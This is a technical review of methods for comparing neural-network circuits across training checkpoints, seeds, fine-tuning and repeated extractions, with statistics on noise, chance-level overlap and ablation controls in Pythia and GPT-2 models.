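Two models with equal loss can still differ internally. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for a linear model, where the loss fixes the overall size of the errors but not their pattern. Suppose two models predict wx + b for the inputs 1 and −1. One is too high by 1 on both inputs, and the other is too high by 1 on the first and too low by 1 on the second. Their squared losses are equal, but the first model has to change *b* to correct its errors and the second has to change *w*. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives the same warning about language models, after reporting two pretraining runs whose losses differed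 by 2.08 nats at step 128 but were similar at the end.

Comparing networks at equal loss can help show whether a training setting changes what they learn or just how fast they learn it. When Zhang and colleagues compared small networks at equal training loss, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared, so it had mainly changed how fast the networks learned. Changing an optimiser setting that rescales the updates of individual parameters left clear internal differences at equal loss. Zhang and colleagues didn't study circuits, but researchers could compare circuits in the same way.

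Matching on loss or accuracy can also remove a real effect, because both are results of training. If a larger model has a smaller circuit because it has learned the task better, the difference may vanish at equal accuracy. The matched comparison helps test whether size matters apart from skill, but it is misleading as an estimate of the total effect of size.

### Equal accuracy, different heads

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten Pythia-160m models that differ only in training seed. For indirect object identification, they ran each model on one prompt and replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last token with their outputs from a second prompt. They looked for the smallest set of heads for which this swap made the model prefer the second prompt's answer on more than 90% of prompt pairs. These heads carry the answer at the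 last token, so the measure leaves out earlier parts of the circuit.

All ten models solved the task on 91 to 99% of prompts. Two models needed one head, four needed two heads, and three needed three heads. In the remaining model, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one model but on only 23.6% in another.

The heads also changed within a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Meanwhile, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set grew from one head to five. A researcher matching on accuracy could have picked almost any of these checkpoints, and the choice would have changed the mechanism they described. Once accuracy is near its ceiling, matching tokens as well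 and reporting several neighbouring checkpoints is safer.

Across all runs and four tasks, the smallest set changed size in 106 of 161 pairs of successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two points. This count probably overstates how often the mechanism changed, because a set stops qualifying if its success rate slips from 90.1% to 89.9%, and He and colleagues counted a change at any of three thresholds. Their search could also have missed a smaller set at one of the checkpoints. A missed set can't explain the change in 33 of the pairs, however, because they tested every head and found one that was enough on its own at one checkpoint and none at the other.

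### Circuits over 300 billion tokens

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* was the first large study of how circuits develop in language models during training. Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at all 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, greater-than comparison, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun that matches a name. At each checkpoint, they ranked edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

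They compared models at equal token counts. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. The related abilities emerged at about the same time as these heads or shortly afterwards. Larger models did not always learn sooner. At identifying indirect objects, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at a pace closer to Pythia-160m's. The 2-billion-token figure may be specific to Pythia, since the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts a different number for other batch sizes and context lengths.

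Individual heads continued to change roles after the circuits had formed. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, such as the days of the week. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main successor head but lost this role towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

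Tigges and colleagues split indirect object identification into three steps to test whether the algorithm had changed too. In Pythia-160m, induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and name movers and copy-suppression heads adjust the scores of the two names. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the relevant heads by the effect of ablating all heads that could have contributed. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically during training in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

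These results are good evidence that the same types of heads accounted for most of the effect throughout. They are weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stayed the same, because a ratio slightly above 50% leaves room for other contributions. Tigges and colleagues also reselected the heads at every checkpoint, using tests for the functions they expected, and began measuring only once every type was present. They tested only one task.

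Circuit components were more stable in larger models, although the components of the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Circuit size fluctuated without a clear pattern.

The number of components, averaged over checkpoints, correlated with model size at 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect objects and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than correlation is significant.

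### Which checkpoints count as evidence?

Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does poorly, generally mean little. Under their 80% rule, if a trained model favours the correct name by 3 logits, its circuit has to preserve a lead of 2.4. But if an early checkpoint favours it by 0.02 logits, the circuit only needs a lead of 0.016, which an arbitrary set of edges could produce by chance. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that there may be no task behaviour to localise if the model can't solve the task.

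Researchers should set the same minimum accuracy for every model in advance and exclude checkpoints below it. The average circuit sizes from Tigges and colleagues include all checkpoints, and those for the indirect-object task also include Pythia-70m, which never learned the task.

Checkpoints that pass this test are still not independent observations. The weights at step 50,000 come from applying a thousand updates to the weights at step 49,000, so anything unusual about a run tends to persist. Suppose a circuit's size correlates at 0.95 between successive checkpoints, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional checkpoint of separation. For estimating the circuit's average size, n checkpoints are then worth roughly n(1 − 0.95)/(1 + 0.95) independent observations, which is about four for 143 checkpoints.

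Trends during training can create false associations across checkpoints, just as model size can across models. Researchers can remove much of a shared trend by correlating changes from one checkpoint to the next instead of the values at each checkpoint, but the result still describes only one run.

### Training seeds as replicates

A claim that one model design forms larger circuits than another covers all the networks each design could produce. Each training run is one observation of its design, no matter how many prompts or checkpoints a researcher uses. He et al. found between one and five heads carrying the same answer in models of one design, so a gap of four heads between single runs of two designs could come from the seeds alone. Other seeds are unnecessary if the claim is about one particular network, such as a deployed model.

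*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main resource for such comparisons. It adds nine Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. The code, data and hyperparameters stayed the same. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences, so comparing the runs cannot show which of the two caused a difference.

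Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers often differed. On multiple-choice questions, Cohen's κ between a model and the original of the same size was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in loss and unusually low final accuracy.

The variation also depended on model size. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide training into phases. The third transition between phases came at about step 61,000 in the 160M models, with a standard deviation of 1,500 steps. In the 410M models it came at about step 73,000, with a standard deviation of 20,900 steps, even without the two outliers. The spread measured at one model size therefore may not apply to another.

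Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used seeds to study a specific component, heads that attend to the previous token. The experiment covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints. For each head, Trott calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it,

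R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token *i* to token *i* − 1, and the sum runs from the second token to the last.

In all four model sizes, the strongest previous-token attention rose sharply around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based on training step explained 95% of the variance across all seeds and sizes. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

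The heads' location was less regular than their timing. In Pythia-14M, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott lists timing and position among several ways that components of different models can correspond.

The 95% figure makes the timing look more precise than the experiment could establish. Most of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, largely before the rise, and few fall between steps 1,000 and 50,000. A smooth curve can fit such data well even if the exact start varies between seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) samples more densely, following heads that help resolve ambiguous words in nine seeds of Pythia-14M through all 154 checkpoints. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the model's predictions.

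The timing of whole abilities varies more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes and recorded when each model first gave the correct answer to a prompt that repeats a sequence of numbers. The step varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. Larger models learned earlier on average, and all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. This is compatible with Trott's result, because the circuit for this task is complete only when two heads have formed, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies.

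At a given training step, one seed may have a circuit that another still lacks. Researchers can separate differences in timing from differences in mechanism by reporting when the ability appears in each run, then comparing the circuits a fixed number of tokens after that point.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Separately trained models have no natural pairing of heads, since the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of an existing model, so each of its heads has a known predecessor. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared attention statistics between models after grouping heads by depth. Agreement averaged 0.99 between base models and models derived from them, 0.78 between other members of the same family and 0.37 between different architectures. It was about zero when the heads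 were in random order. These figures suggest that fine-tuning changes attention very little overall, but because the heads were grouped, they don't prove that each head kept its function.

This shared ancestry allows researchers to move activations from one model to the other, a method known as cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses two prompts and one model, whereas this method uses one prompt and two models. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, applied it to GPT-2 small and fine-tuned versions of it:

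1. Run the original model on a prompt such as "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", then measure by how many logits "Mary" leads "John".
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and store what one attention head does.
3. Run the original model again with the stored activity in place of that head's own, and let the later layers respond.
4. Subtract the first lead from the new one, average the difference over many prompts, and repeat for every head.

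Chhabra and colleagues used two versions of the third step. Pattern patching transfers only the attention pattern, so the original head attends where the fine-tuned head attended but still computes its output with its own weights. Output patching transfers the fine-tuned head's entire output. The two versions can have opposite effects. For head 11 of layer 8 in one corrupted model, transferring the pattern lowered performance, but transferring the output raised it.

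Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct sentences and others on corrupted ones. After three passes through the correct sentences, the right name led by an average of 11.56 logits, compared with 3.55 in the original model. One corrupted dataset ended each sentence with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through it, the lead was −11.06. When they patched heads from this model into the original, the largest effects came mostly from heads in the original circuit.

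A large effect from patching a head doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed that head, because its activity also depends on the outputs of earlier layers. Chhabra and colleagues trained a model to end sentences with random names, and its name movers stopped copying the correct name. The team traced this failure to S-inhibition heads, which had begun to suppress both names. Transferring a name mover's attention pattern would show the failure but not where it started, so researchers also have to patch the earlier heads or give the fine-tuned head its original inputs.

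For the comparison to isolate the content of the training data, several things have to stay the same:

- **Starting checkpoint.** Every version has to begin from the same weights, or the heads no longer correspond. Chhabra and colleagues always started from GPT-2 small.
- **Data budget.** They used 6,360 examples in each dataset, with the same batch size and learning rate. Corrupted and correct fine-tuning also have to run for the same number of passes, so the leads of 11.56 and −11.06 are not a matched pair.
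- **Selection rule.** The prompts, the ablation method and the threshold for including a head have to be the same for every version. Otherwise, a circuit can appear to grow because the researcher applied a looser rule.

Chhabra and colleagues also tested publicly available versions of GPT-2 that were not trained on a fixed budget. The correct name led by 5.39 logits in a model fine-tuned on instructions and by 3.46 in one fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. These models differ in the content and amount of their training, so either could explain the gap.

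As a further control, the study fine-tuned the corrupted models again on correct sentences. Their performance recovered, and their circuits again resembled the original one, which makes it less likely that additional training alone caused the earlier damage. However, all of these models come from a single pretrained network. Researchers could test whether corrupted fine-tuning generally acts on existing circuits by repeating the experiment from each of the ten PolyPythias seeds of one size and treating each seed as one observation.

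## How much do two circuits differ when nothing has changed?

Extracting a circuit twice from the same model, for the same task and condition, usually gives two different results. A difference between conditions or checkpoints means little unless it exceeds this background variation.

Makou and colleagues measured the variation by repeating every extraction three times with new prompts. The table compares the Jaccard similarity of circuits from the same frequency band with that of circuits from different bands. The last column shows how many more edges two same-band circuits share than two circuits from different bands, calculated from the average circuit sizes.

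| Model | Same band | Different bands | Gap (95% interval) | Extra shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023 to 0.042) | 8 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024 to 0.041) | 36 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.022) | 55 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) | 11 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) | 46 |

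In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for the same word-frequency band have a similarity of 0.385, and circuits for different bands have a similarity of 0.366. Circuits for different bands therefore share only about 46 fewer edges, in circuits of about 2,300. The 0.366 is not good evidence on its own that the model copies rare and common words differently, because similarity is almost as low when the band stays the same.

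The gap is above zero in all five models, so the band influences ACDC's output. But part of the gap may come from circuit size. In Pythia-1.4b, low-frequency circuits are about 27% larger than very-high-frequency ones, so their similarity could be at most 0.79, even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. Circuits from the same band are closer in size, so this limit hardly affects them.

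Most of the instability is in edges that barely made it into the circuit. Of the edges found in only one of the five conditions, 87 to 93% appeared in just one of the three draws. Makou and colleagues also ranked all edges by EAP-IG score and checked which of ACDC's edges would be missing from an EAP-IG circuit of the same size. Between 59 and 84% of the condition-specific edges would be missing, compared with 20 to 32% of the edges common to all conditions.

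The table also suggests that extraction becomes noisier in larger models, but ACDC used fewer prompts in the three largest, which adds noise too. The number of prompts isn't the whole explanation, because Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m had the same number and their same-band similarities still differ by 0.2.

### How many draws does a comparison need?

With one draw per condition, a researcher has no same-condition pairs to compare and so cannot estimate the noise. Two draws give one pair per condition, three give three, and five give ten.

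Makou and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of detecting the gaps they found would require two draws for Pythia-160m, three for Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m, four for Pythia-1.4b and five for Pythia-1b. They used three draws, which gave a 69% chance in Pythia-1b. In that model, a random same-band pair is more similar than a random different-band pair only 65% of the time, so a researcher who compared one pair of each kind would often get the order wrong.

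These draw counts are probably too low. Each model's 105 pairs come from only 15 circuits, so one unusual circuit can shift 14 of the similarities.

A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the band labels of whole circuits. Makou and colleagues used one to test whether the edges that two circuits share matter at the same token positions. They shuffled the five labels within each draw. Relabelling every draw in the same way leaves the pairs unchanged, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 distinct outcomes. They found small but clear differences between bands in every model (p = 0.0011 or less). The same test would work equally well for edge overlap.

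The compute needed for extraction limits the number of draws. Three draws per condition took about 447 GPU-hours with ACDC, so a hundred would take about 15,000. Gradient-based methods are fast enough to repeat a hundred times, but they add errors of their own.

### Why the same method finds different edges

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. An edge's importance is its average effect over all the prompts a task could include, and a researcher sees only some of them. In GPT-2 small, they measured every edge's exact effect for individual prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used EAP scores instead, it was often larger than the mean.

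If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. The circuit will therefore often omit an edge whose true score is 5% above the cut-off and include another whose true score is just below it. Using 1,000 prompts reduces the error only to about 3%.

Méloux and colleagues then extracted EAP-IG circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, varying the data in three ways. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

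| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard similarity | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows probably differ in more than whether the prompts were resampled or rewritten, because resampling should in theory produce about as much variation as drawing new samples of the same size. One known difference is that the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement, a task on which the Llama circuits had a high error. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that resampling prompts disturbs a circuit more than rewriting them.

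The lowest overlaps in the study, 0.086 and 0.071, come from an experiment that kept the data fixed and changed the extraction settings. Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a median circuit that represents all of them. The circuits are so small that one can work out how many edges they share. On the greater-than task, a circuit of 10 edges shared three with a median circuit of 28, an overlap of 3/35, or 0.086. On the indirect-object task, a circuit of nine edges shared one with a median circuit of six, an overlap of 1/14, or 0.071.

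These two figures are weak evidence about circuits that work well. The indirect-object circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts, so none of them explains much of its behaviour. On greater-than, the difference in the circuits' sizes alone would have kept their similarity below 0.36. The experiment does show that extraction settings can change a circuit almost completely.

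A better estimate of each edge's importance can reduce the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps and record the activation a_k and the gradient g_k at each step. Their scores are

EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k (a_(k+1) − a_k).

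EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and from 3 to 4 in the second, where it is 5. The output changes by 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, which matches CEAP's score, but EAP-IG gives 4 × (1 + 5)/2 = 12. Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches add up, CEAP always ranks them by their true effects, whereas EAP-IG may not.

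They tested both methods on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, and were about equally faithful.

### Noise or several circuits?

Some of the variation may be real, because a model can use different components for different prompts. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

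Averaging over a mixture of templates can turn this variety into apparent noise. Suppose that edge A scores 10 on one type of prompt and 0 on another, and that the cut-off is 6. With equal numbers of both types, A averages 5 and stays out of the circuit. It enters the circuit if more than 60% of the sampled prompts happen to be of the first type, which has a probability of 13% with 20 prompts and about 2% with 100. The researcher can prevent this by fixing the proportions of the two types.

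Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with another method, ACC++, which traces a circuit from a single run of the model on one prompt. For each attention head, it searches for the earlier components that make the head attend to a particular token. It removes their contributions one by one, starting with the most influential, until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the search for each component it found.

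On indirect object identification, the circuits for individual prompts formed clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters depended mainly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160m they depended on smaller changes in wording. A researcher who compares the two models on a mixed set of prompts is therefore comparing averages over different kinds of clusters. Changing the proportion of prompts with each name order could alter the GPT-2 circuit much more than the Pythia one.

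The agreement between the two studies makes it less likely that the clusters are an artefact of one method, since CEAP needs corrupted prompts and Franco and colleagues use neither corrupted prompts nor patching. But circuits for single prompts also depend on the tracing method. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ACC++ finds an average of 154 edges per prompt, while an earlier version found 639.

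Researchers can distinguish differences between templates from noise by drawing two independent samples for each template. If circuits from the same template agree much more than circuits from different ones, the difference between templates is reproducible. Researchers can then compare models one template at a time, or at least use the same mixture of templates for every model. Wu and colleagues are pessimistic about finding one circuit for a whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also found no strong evidence that training models with mostly zero weights solves the problem.

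Faithfulness scores for single prompts can also vary widely simply because they are ratios. Each score is the circuit's response to the clean prompt divided by the model's, and Wu and colleagues measure its distance from 1. If the model's response is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.84, the distance is 0.05. If the responses are 0.01 and 0.05, the circuit is still off by 0.04, but the distance is 4. Extreme scores therefore often come from prompts to which the model barely responds.

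### How much overlap would chance produce?

Repeated extraction gives a realistic upper limit for the overlap of two circuits. Chance gives a lower one, which depends on circuit size. In a graph with *N* edges, two circuits that each keep a random fraction *p* share about *p*²*N* edges and contain 2*pN* − *p*²*N* different edges in total, so the chance level is about

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p).

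For circuits that keep different fractions *p* and *q*, it is pq/(p + q − pq).

One way to correct for chance is to calculate (J − J₀)/(1 − J₀), where *J* is the observed similarity and J₀ is the chance level. The result is 0 at chance and 1 for identical circuits. Another way is to divide *J* by J₀. The table shows both corrections for the same-band similarities from Makou and colleagues.

| Model | Edge fraction | Chance level | Observed | Corrected | Multiple of chance |
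|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.183 | 0.795 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.066 | 0.589 | 0.56 | 9 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.048 | 0.478 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.022 | 0.446 | 0.43 | 20 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.014 | 0.385 | 0.38 | 27 |

The two corrections rank the models in opposite orders. Pythia-70m's circuits come closest to being identical, while the overlap between Pythia-1.4b's circuits exceeds chance by the largest factor. Neither correction makes overlap fully comparable across model sizes.

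Each model's own repeated extractions are a better reference for measuring the effect of a condition. The similarity between bands divided by the similarity within them is between 0.95 and 0.97 in all five models. The raw similarity between bands falls by half from the smallest model to the largest, but changing the band has about the same small effect in every model relative to the noise.

The formula also assumes that every edge is equally likely to enter a circuit. If a graph has 1,000 edges and each circuit keeps 100, the formula gives a chance level of 0.05. But suppose 80 of each circuit's edges come from the 100 in the first layers, and only 20 from the other 900. Two circuits drawn at random under this pattern share about 64 early edges and 0.4 later ones, so their expected similarity is 64.4/135.6, or 0.47. An observed similarity of 0.45 would then be nine times the simple chance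 level, but would show only that both circuits are concentrated in the early layers.

A layer-matched baseline removes this effect by drawing random circuits with the same number of edges in each layer. Researchers can also match component type. In Pythia-70m, same-band similarity is 0.93 for MLP edges and 0.70 for attention edges, so two circuits can overlap more just because they contain more MLP edges.

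### Ties that looked like agreement

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives an example in which most of the overlap came from the order of a list. Sheng and Fu trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Given a statement such as "p and q" and the available assumptions, a model had to predict the next command in the proof. Each model had eight layers with 128 heads. Sheng and Fu trained a dense model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero, both with reinforcement learning, and then compared them.

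They compared the circuits by attention head and by group of connections. For heads, they counted the selected connections that pass through each head and took the ten heads with the most. For groups, they classified connections by layer, by the types of component they link and by whether those components also serve simpler proofs, then took the ten highest-scoring groups. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of these lists for problems both models solved and for near misses.

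| Comparison | Solved problems | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by position in the list | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups, uniform random baseline | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| Groups, score-weighted random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by choosing the head that came first in the list. This creates overlap between models. Suppose two heads stand out in each model, a different pair in each, and all the others are tied. The remaining eight places then go to the same eight heads at the start of the list. The models share eight of twelve heads, a similarity of 0.67, although they have no important head in common.

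An ordinary significance test did not reveal the problem. The observed similarity of 0.666 looked highly significant (p < 0.001) against a uniform random baseline for the heads, which averaged 0.199. Comparing models trained from different seeds was more informative. Separately trained models would not normally have their important heads at the same indices, even if they shared a mechanism, yet head overlap between seeds reached 0.953 when 90% of the weights were zero.

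Sheng and Fu also scored individual weights with a method that produced no ties among the top ten heads. The average overlap across nine tasks was 0.00585, close to the 0.00534 expected for random heads. That amounts to one shared head in one task and none in the other eight. But because head numbers are arbitrary, low overlap doesn't prove that the two models work differently.

The results for groups of connections don't depend on head numbers, but their interpretation depends on the baseline. The similarity of 0.163 has a p-value of 0.040 against the uniform baseline, which picks at random from all groups that made at least one top-ten list. The p-value is 0.32 against the score-weighted baseline, which is more likely to pick groups with high scores.

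The score-weighted baseline can also hide real agreement. If the same ten groups held nearly all of the score in both models, the random lists would almost always contain those groups too, and the baseline would be so close to 1 that a perfect match would barely exceed it. When a result is near this baseline, the scores alone can account for the overlap, but the scores may be similar because the models share a mechanism. The comparison with the 75% sparse model was also the least favourable. For models with 25, 50 and 90% of their weights at zero, similarity to the dense model was 0.287, 0.326 and 0.167, against baselines of 0.215, 0.186 and 0.109.

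Baselines also explain an apparent effect of depth. Before reinforcement learning, similarity between dense and sparse models was about 0.14 with eight layers and 0.41 with four. The matching random baselines were about 0.15 and 0.39, so the higher similarity in the shallower models was due to chance.

Extracting circuits twice from the same model gave a similarity of 0.78 to 0.80. The random baseline was about 0.6 in the dense model but 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model, probably because the sparse model had few groups to choose from. For example, two random sets of ten groups out of twelve have an average similarity of 0.72. A measure that compares the order of the groups gave 0.86 to 0.88, against about 0.4 for random orders, so the two extractions agreed on which groups mattered most.

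Any fixed similarity threshold is a problem because the overlap expected by chance varies between models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Sheng and Fu's sparse model comes close to that value almost by chance, while Pythia-1.4b falls far short of it even though its overlap is 27 times the chance level. The threshold would be more informative if reported with the chance level.

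Circuit size was more reproducible than the choice of components. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning and ranked them by the share of the model's components in the resulting circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction, and whether they represented a head's queries and keys as one component or two. However, two of the three conditions switched places when they allowed a higher loss after pruning. Circuits of equal size can also contain different components.

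Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which kind of circuit they extracted, the extraction rule and threshold, how they scored components and broke ties, and which random baseline they used. Researchers should also state how they represented queries and keys, at what level they compared the circuits, and which negative controls they ran.

### Matched controls for ablations

Ablation experiments need a noise floor too, because removing almost any component does some damage. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested this in GPT-2 small with prompts that repeat a sequence of four words and stop before the last word. Huang split 200 prompts in half, chose the five most important heads on one half and measured their effect on the other.

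Measuring heads' effects on the same prompts used to select them exaggerates those effects. If none of the model's 144 heads had any effect, the five highest estimates would still average about two standard deviations above zero because of noise. On new prompts, the average for those five heads would fall to about zero.

Ablating one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats on the new prompts. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and with 1,000 sets from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. No control set had as large an average effect as the selected heads. With 1,000 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the reported p = 0.001 is the strongest result the test could give.

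The ranking of all 144 heads was also very similar on the two halves, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. Single-head effects can therefore be much more reproducible than sets of edges, at least in a small model on a simple task.

It was less clear whether the heads were specific to copying. Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic prompts from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats (p = 0.078), and it fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger run with 500 prompts. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic prompts right, so accuracy could not fall. Log-probability could still change, but a task the model can do would be a better control, because the ablation could then disrupt a working ability.

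Two researchers can also get different results for the same head if they implement the ablation differently. GPT-2 calculates each head's output separately, then mixes the outputs in a final projection. Huang found existing code that set part of the mixed output to zero, which removes part of every head's contribution. Its results correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

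Random components can be too easy a control. Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits for the simple steps that make up a longer proof, and the dense model preserved 92.6% of its original predictions. Random sets of components with the same size, layers and types preserved 29.8%. But circuits for the wrong simple steps preserved 77.4%, so most of the advantage over random components was not specific to the proof. Features the tasks share, such as their format, may explain part of that advantage.

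Floor effects can also distort a matched control. Sheng and Fu ablated components that appear in the circuit for a longer proof but not in the circuits for its simple steps. As a control, they ablated the same number of other components, matched by layer, type and score. For each set, they subtracted the average accuracy loss on the simple steps from the loss on the longer proof, then took the difference between the two results.

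For one type of proof in the dense model, this difference was 70 percentage points in favour of the components specific to the longer proof. Yet ablating all of those components left accuracy on that proof unchanged at 30%. The calculation gives 70 if ablating the other components reduces all accuracies to zero, because accuracy then falls by 100 points on the simple steps but only 30 on the longer proof. Researchers should report the accuracies for both sets as well as the difference between them.

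## Do circuits that look different compute something different?

Low overlap shows that two circuits contain different edges, but a model may have several sets of edges that can do the same job. A more direct test is to run each circuit on the other condition's prompts. If a circuit for rare words copies common words just as well, there is little reason to think the model needs a separate mechanism for each.

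### Testing every circuit on every condition

A transfer matrix lists the accuracy of each circuit on each condition. Makou and colleagues made a small one for Pythia-160m with two versions of the copying task. The standard prompts had ten unrelated tokens between the two copies of the sequence, and the short prompts had none.

| Circuit from | Short prompts | Standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
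| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The circuit found on standard prompts and the circuit found on short prompts have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.539. Yet the standard-prompt circuit performs better on short prompts than the short-prompt circuit does.

A circuit can do worse on its own prompts just because they are harder. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for low-frequency words are right on 79.9% of their own prompts but 91.3% of the other prompts. As in the agreement study, subtracting the average of the other cells from the average of the diagonal removes differences between prompts and between circuits, if these effects are additive. In the table, this gives 87.6 − 84.7, an advantage of about 2.9 points for circuits on their own condition.

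In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the two higher word-frequency bands score 71.7% on prompts from the two lower bands, where the lower bands' own circuits average about 83%. There is no loss in the other direction, with lower-band circuits scoring 92.1% on higher-band prompts. Rarer words may need additional mechanisms, or the lower-band circuits may do better because they are about 21% larger and extra edges may help most on hard prompts. Makou and colleagues favour the size explanation. On subject-verb agreement, where low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, the pattern reversed in four of the five models. Comparing circuits with equal numbers of edges would be a better test.

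### Transfer efficiency

Whole circuits may transfer well just because they have many edges in common. Transfer efficiency is meant to isolate the edges that differ:

1. Extract a circuit in each condition.
2. Find the edges that all the circuits share, called the universal core, and measure the core's accuracy on every condition.
3. Add the edges specific to one condition to the core.
4. Measure how much accuracy rises on that condition, and how much it rises on average on the others.
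5. Divide the average gain on the other conditions by the gain on the edges' own condition.

A result of 1 means the added edges help equally in all conditions. A result near 0 means they help only in their own condition, and a negative result means they do harm in the others.

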